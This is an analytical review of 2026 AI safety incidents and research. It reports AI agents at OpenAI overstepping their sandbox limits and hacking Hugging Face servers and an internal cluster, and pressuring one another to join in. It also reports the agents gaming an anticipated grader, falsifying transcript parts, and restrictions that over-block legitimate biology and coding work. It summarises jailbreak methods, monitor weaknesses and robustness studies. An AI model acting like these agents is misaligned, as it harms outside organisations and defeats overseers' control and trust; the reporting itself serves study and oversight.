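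Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only one known technique. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, so the main safeguard had held for the short time it was in use, and the failure was at the edge of what it covered.

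Part of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. The industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one. Their proposal rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. It would probably score high on ease of use.

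### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government had asked for the delay, reportedly over similar hacking concerns. OpenAI agreed as a short-term step but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. It described the models' safeguards as its most robust so far.

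The delay addressed only misuse by outsiders, but the worst problems came from the model's own conduct. Besides cheating in METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the group, was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's internal testing. A staged release to customers does not protect against a model already running inside the company. OpenAI has since concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public version, which it had not applied internally, would have prevented the break-in.

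### The pause and release of Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical rules to its next model, Astra. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, and it announced this the next day. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

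The word "pause" refers to several different measures. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August it stopped internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security rules, such as isolation from the internet, and let others continue. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so on the public evidence this was the company's own decision.

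In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, it used two zero-day vulnerabilities that the testers had not known about. These results led OpenAI to say on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical definition, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

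OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers to catch the jailbreaks that still worked, along with stricter rules for accounts it considered risky. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. For the public version, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

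These are large improvements over one generation, and OpenAI delayed the release to make some of them. But OpenAI itself decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and it gave no figure for that risk. Astra did well in Gray Swan's cheating tests, but we can infer little from that about how much effort a determined user needs to get hacking help from it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

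On 28 September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks but was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. It also scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of such behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay and attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

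No capability threshold was involved. Jain described a trade-off between two faults, since a model that persists when something blocks its way may also persist when the obstacle is a rule. After the GPT-4o flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and here it did so before any customer could be affected. The decision cost less than the Astra pause because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Nobody can know what the public version would have done.

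### What legitimate users paid

Fable 5 had a biology safeguard when it launched in June, but a precise one took at least two months longer. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and schoolwork. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests on subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

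Anthropic calls this over-blocking a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately stop requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak which gets slightly past them reaches only other harmless material. The cost is high because real misuse is rare. If a fraction $p$ of requests is harmful, and a classifier catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of its flags that are correct is

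$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. These numbers are invented, but any classifier that looks for something rare has this problem.

At launch, Anthropic said classifiers fired in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The rate can vary widely between users, since a security engineer may trigger the classifiers all day while a novelist may never do so. The new classifier that Anthropic added in response to Amazon's bypass flagged more harmless programming work. Fable 5.1 later produced 60% fewer false alarms on cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because Anthropic had begun allowing users to search for vulnerabilities, though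 not to write exploits for them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, without telling users when the restriction applied. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologised and made the restriction visible. The fallback to an older model is also a security risk because it can let in prompt injections.

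OpenAI warned that its monitors for Astra can similarly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started by a customer's own software stops. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of monitored internal work.

### The open-weight objection

Critics argue that these restrictions burden honest customers while attackers use other models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, Nick Mo, head of Ridge Security Technology, says that open-weight models already have similar capabilities and that criminals use versions with the refusals removed. Techzine expects open-weight models of the Mythos class within a few years, and doubts that Chinese developers would follow American rules.

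The Fable 5 episode supports part of this objection. An open-weight model found the same flaws as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, so blocking that particular request protected very little. But those flaws were simple, and matching Fable 5 on them is far easier than breaking out of a hardened browser, as Astra did. For the most advanced abilities, the objection is mainly about how long a restriction stays useful. Even a few months' lead lets Glasswing's partners find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find first.

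John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies had warned others for more than a year that safeguards were needed without adopting them themselves, and that they need outside oversight. The government stepped in twice in 2026. It acted on Fable 5 within three days of release but did not publish the standard it had applied.

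## What happened when models caused harm during internal testing?

The most thoroughly documented failure of 2026 happened in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of this, so there is no public release date from which to measure a lag. The relevant dates are when OpenAI started running the model, when staff noticed what it was doing, and when they stopped it.

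An outside warning had come in May, when METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of an AI run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions, computing jobs that no monitor covered, and monitors that were trivial to fool. He also found the models so bad at key steps that they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

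For that report, METR also began a catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far, 25 of which involve both exceeding the task and some form of deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the list does not show how often agents behave this way.

### From the first note to the disclosure

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. But the models could still install software from an internal server that was connected to the internet.

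According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

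A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the server during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A security tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents' traffic knocked out the server on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a replacement. Building the replacement also wiped the message board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response didn't realise how important the message board was. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

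The repair worked for about a day. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet by another route and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online, and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July agents used the credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers, read some internal data and download four private code repositories.

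Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day staff connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and began containing the agents. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

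| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could have acted on | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees the message board activity and forbidden internet access | About 55 |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents in ExploitGym | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the server | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to the agents | 1 |

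Rules that apply only to released models could miss a case like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in this case.

### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count each run of a model on one task as an agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the resumed tests. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents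 involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work. One, which gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

Impossible tasks caused much of this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each task required the agent to exploit a particular flaw, and ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent and let some agents work far longer than its commercial products allow.

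OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

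Keeping answer keys off the web would have done little to prevent the attack, since the agents already had the answers. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would have addressed the cause more directly.

Training had also taught the research model to work around obstacles. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no control for setting it. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on. Agents had also begun sharing data with each other without permission far more often, which OpenAI thinks grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

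Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

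### The protections that were missing

The ExploitGym tests ran without several protections that OpenAI uses elsewhere. For customers, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, a system prompt instructs the model to stay within its task, and in OpenAI's coding tool a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also used monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and in most of its staff's coding agents.

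There was a good reason to leave the classifiers off, since a test of how well a model can hack is useless if a filter blocks the hacking. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that only watch, because they don't affect the score. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large training runs and the models its staff used. It therefore ranked this capability test as less risky, even though the test gave very persistent agents hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off.

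OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, there was a clear lag in deploying the monitors, but the claim is limited because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and, for its review of the incident, tuned the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it now knew had occurred. It gives no comparable estimate for the monitors it had in early July.

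An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Staff had three chances to intervene before the breach, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the tests or training continued or soon resumed. The signs may have been easier to dismiss because agents are supposed to hack in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI agrees that some should have triggered an earlier response.

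OpenAI also tried giving the model the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. In preliminary experiments, this could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A reduction of that size may still be too small for a test on this scale. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of attacking something outside their task, about 200 would do it. If the chance fell to 0.01%, the expected number would be two, and the chance of at least one attack would still be about 86%. Two agents could not have done everything the 700 did, although it took only one to start the message board.

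Containment failed partly because safety methods lagged behind the models' capabilities. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws. Nobody had a proven way to contain thousands of cooperating agents that could discover new flaws, or to train a model to stop reliably when a task was impossible. Ordinary precautions would still have helped. Many agents shared a single login to the server, which also let them see one another's activity, and security engineers have long advised against such arrangements.

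### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they substantially revised their findings each time. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, starting on 7 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw was from that date or later. The agreement did not cover the first signs in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs, so Wijk and colleagues did not check whether monitoring would have given more than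 a day's warning. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether this was one of them.

The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, which affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

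The team received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and had itself taken part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, which the agents apparently meant to use against the automatic grader rather than people.

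These limits matter less for the main facts. The message board, the transcripts and OpenAI's own report all show a large coordinated attack, and OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating it. The counts and the explanation of the agents' motives are less certain, and the investigation barely examines why OpenAI failed to stop the agents.

OpenAI's report also leaves much of that last question open. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning and none of the staff's. OpenAI did quote the models' reasoning in an accompanying blog post. The criticism about staff is harder to answer, because OpenAI discloses the advice to let the test continue on 27 June but gives no reasons for it.

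### Incidents at other organisations

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An independent company testing the model had set up the test incorrectly, which gave the model internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic had also disclosed security incidents involving its AI systems by then.

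During a test on a simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that the UK AI Security Institute regarded as unsanctioned. OpenAI reports that the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, registered accounts with outside companies and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held material for attacking the simulated network. The attempt failed, and OpenAI knows of no real system that contacted the server.

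The leftover token suggests that one agent's misbehaviour can help another in a later test. Similarly, at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents responsible is therefore not enough if their files and credentials remain.

In the Meta and UK cases, another organisation was running the test. Even if a developer secures its own sandboxes, its model can still cause harm through an outside tester's mistake, so testers have to share responsibility for safeguards.

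OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found many more cases. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many of them were harmed.

### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI first stopped running its advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and moved the saved copies to restricted storage.

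OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also had concerns about Astra's hacking ability, so the incident was not the only reason for the changes. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

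OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, it extended this to all tool use. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

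This rule deals with the failure to act as well as the failure to notice. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. The new rule would have required them to stop it if the system had classed the alert as serious enough.

OpenAI also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The existing framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the rewrite is meant to cover training and internal use more fully. OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December.

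*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It noted that "pacing" was a milder word than "pause" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said then that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training too.

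### The September escape and the restart

By September OpenAI had replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web where agents could practise browsing. On 20 September a model got out through a configuration error. OpenAI again paused its most advanced training, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

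During this pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and a way to communicate with each other through shared hardware, but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

The September escape is evidence that the lag also occurred outside deployment. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its systems, and a model still got out. The outcome was much better than in July, however, because the model gained only limited access and OpenAI contained it. The new testing also let OpenAI find some weaknesses before a model in training could exploit them.

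In another review, published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

By December OpenAI was again training and running its most advanced models, but it had not restored live internet access during training. It plans to wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company had not said what those safeguards would be.

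## Are newer models safer than older ones?

Newer models generally refuse plainly harmful requests more often than older ones, and a few developers have made theirs much harder to jailbreak. But individual upgrades often make something worse. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it scored worse than its predecessor on some safety tests, and outside researchers have found similar regressions in released models by giving an old model and its successor the same test. Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on what they measure.

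### Plainly harmful requests

The comparison with the most models is *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which put 72 models in charge of a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medicine. The commands contained no tricks. GPT-5.4, itself one of the 72 models, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models broke them 54.4% of the time, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

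The models came out between January 2024 and April 2026, and the later ones tended to be safer. The researchers measured this with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same $n$ models, here by release date and by violation rate. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The result was −0.612. If the data follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the newer of two models picked at random would be safer about 72% of the time.

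The trend was weaker among closed models alone (−0.403) and among open-weight models alone (−0.463). Closed models were much safer, with a median violation rate of 23.7% compared with 72.8% for open-weight models. They probably also made up more of the later releases in the sample, in which case some of the overall trend comes from which models were included. Violations fell steadily across Claude and GPT models but less consistently across Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen.

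A model could score well by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each command into a harmless one and tested those too. On average, models wrongly refused 11.9% of the harmless commands, and wrong refusals were not significantly related to violations across all 72 models. The relation was strong within the Claude family, where models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless commands (ρ = −0.893 across seven models). Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them. At least some of Claude's improvement therefore came with more refusals of legitimate requests.

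Google's models also had uneven results on a persuasion test. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, asks a model to talk someone into a belief or an action, anything from preferring cake over pie to joining a terrorist group. In August 2025, it reported that many models that refuse to help with a crime will readily try to persuade someone else to commit it. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google then made fixes that improved later versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

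*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026. On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, attempted it nearly every time. Across successive versions of Gemini Pro from the previous year, the rate rose and fell with no overall trend, so Google's fix didn't last.

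The size of the regression depends on the prompt and the reasoning setting. The test prompt told the model that this was a research study and that it should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion 75% of the time. When the team set the model to reason at length before answering, the rate was about 25%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the regression is probably real, because Google's own safety report also found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models.

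### Disguised requests

Several upgrades have also made models easier to trick. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts designed to draw out illegal, unethical or false material. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half put part of the request in a picture. The researchers gave the same prompts to two generations of four model families, and people who didn't know which model had written each response rated how harmful it was.

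| Older and newer model | All prompts that succeeded | Text only | With a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text-only prompts, so the overall increase in successful attacks came entirely from prompts with pictures. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones. Any harmful content counted as a successful attack, so a long answer with one mildly harmful passage counted as much as a dangerous one.

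Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. Stricter raters in the second group could have raised the later figures, but they would have raised them for every family, and the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell. The paper also reports GPT-4o's success rates inconsistently, as 4.3% for text and 6.7% with pictures in its text but 30% and 9% in its table. GPT and Claude get worse overall on either set of figures, but it is unclear by how much.

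Researchers have found such mixed results since the early days of ChatGPT. In *Robustness Over Time*, first posted in 2023 and later extended, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) followed successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models. They tested whether altered wording made a model misclassify text, whether automated tools could jailbreak it, and whether it would choose an invented answer over a correct one. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better, but it did worse on the other two tests than both the version before it and the version after it. Testing that update only for jailbreaks would have missed what it made worse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o brought small overall gains, while the Llama 3 models did poorly throughout.

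### Old attacks on new models

Reusing an old set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program to search for successful attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The program started with 400 standard harmful requests and combined them with disguises such as role-play or a simple code. Across 200 rounds, it kept the most successful attack of each type and varied it further. Mitra ran this search three times against each model, and another model judged whether the responses were harmful.

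| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Success of the original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Success of attacks developed against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. Mitra then tried the attacks developed against each model on the other three. Attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time. A developer that reused the attacks developed against Gemma 2 would have seen their success rate fall from 19.0% to below 7% and might have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, but a new search showed that it was more vulnerable. The old attacks failed because the program had fitted them to a different model, and they did about as badly on older models as on newer ones.

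This makes the increases that Ford and colleagues measured more convincing. Old prompts would normally favour the newer model, if either, because its developer has had time to train against similar ones.

The Gemma evidence is weak, however. Each model has only three results. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so chance would produce a split that extreme 10% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and Mitra claims no statistical significance. The models also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so it is hard to say what caused the regression.

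The rates also depend on what counts as a success. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, even if it contained nothing harmful. This made the rates two to three times as high but didn't change the order of the four models.

Gemma 4's improvement was also concentrated in certain subjects. Attacks on cybercrime topics succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rate fell only from 80% to 53%.

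### The cost of breaking a model

Another approach is to measure how much work an attacker has to do. The best-known sign of progress comes from two biology tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Jailbreaking one system took 10 minutes, while jailbreaking the stronger one took more than 7 hours and required the institute to invent a new method. The institute attributes such gains to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, monitors that run during the conversation, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

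The two systems came out six months apart, but the institute doesn't name them. If different companies made them, much of the gap could come from differences between the companies rather than improvements in safeguards over time. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI also found improvement within a single company: GPT-5's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

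Progress outside biology has been slower. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaking the same model usually took much less time for other kinds of harmful request, and models answered some of these without a jailbreak. Some monitors cover only one subject. A subject with few legitimate uses is also easier to block, because fewer honest users lose access to something they need.

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dollar cost of a jailbreak. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Some put the request in a story, some encode it, and others add fake earlier replies in which the model complied. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts on each of four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal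 if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
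| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Resistance to jailbreaks depended more on the developer than on the model's generation in these tests. The team also tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in them either. xAI's upgrade from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 removed all ten universal jailbreaks that experts had found for biology, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four areas.

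FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, some developers lag behind others, and the weaker models could be fixed without new research. This lag also limits how much the best-protected models can reduce the danger, because someone Claude refuses can try Grok.

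Jailbreaks may still exist where the table shows zero. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000, could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026 as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The cost estimates therefore apply to an attacker who uses this toolkit and doesn't learn from failed attempts.

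### Whether capability brings robustness

The UK AI Security Institute's competition data showed almost no link between how capable a model was and how hard it was to attack. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded, and found an R² of 0.097. Safety may therefore need separate work as models become more capable.

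R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another accounts for. Let $y_i$ be the robustness of model $i$, $\bar y$ the average for all models, and $\hat y_i$ the robustness that the best-fitting line predicts from the model's capability. Then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Models' science scores explain only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² ≈ 0.1). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. The low R² can't establish this alone, since it shows only that capability explains little, but the conclusion fits the large differences FAR.AI found between four leading models.

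In the hospital robot study, Nakao and Takemoto found that larger open-weight models were safer. This seems to disagree with the institute's result, though both studies found a relation that was real but weak. In the hospital robot study, the correlation between size and safety ranking was −0.357, which squares to about 0.13, so size accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in ranking.

The tests also differ in what a model has to do. Nobody was trying to deceive the robot, so a model only had to recognise that unplugging a patient's equipment is harmful. A more capable model may be better at that. But an attacker can exploit greater capability, for instance by using a code that the model can interpret but its classifiers cannot, or by many-shot jailbreaking, which tended to work better on larger models.

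### Safer code or just better code

When a safety score does rise with capability, the gain may not come from safety work. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They calculated a general capability score for dozens of models from standard benchmarks and found that the models' scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could improve its results on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model.

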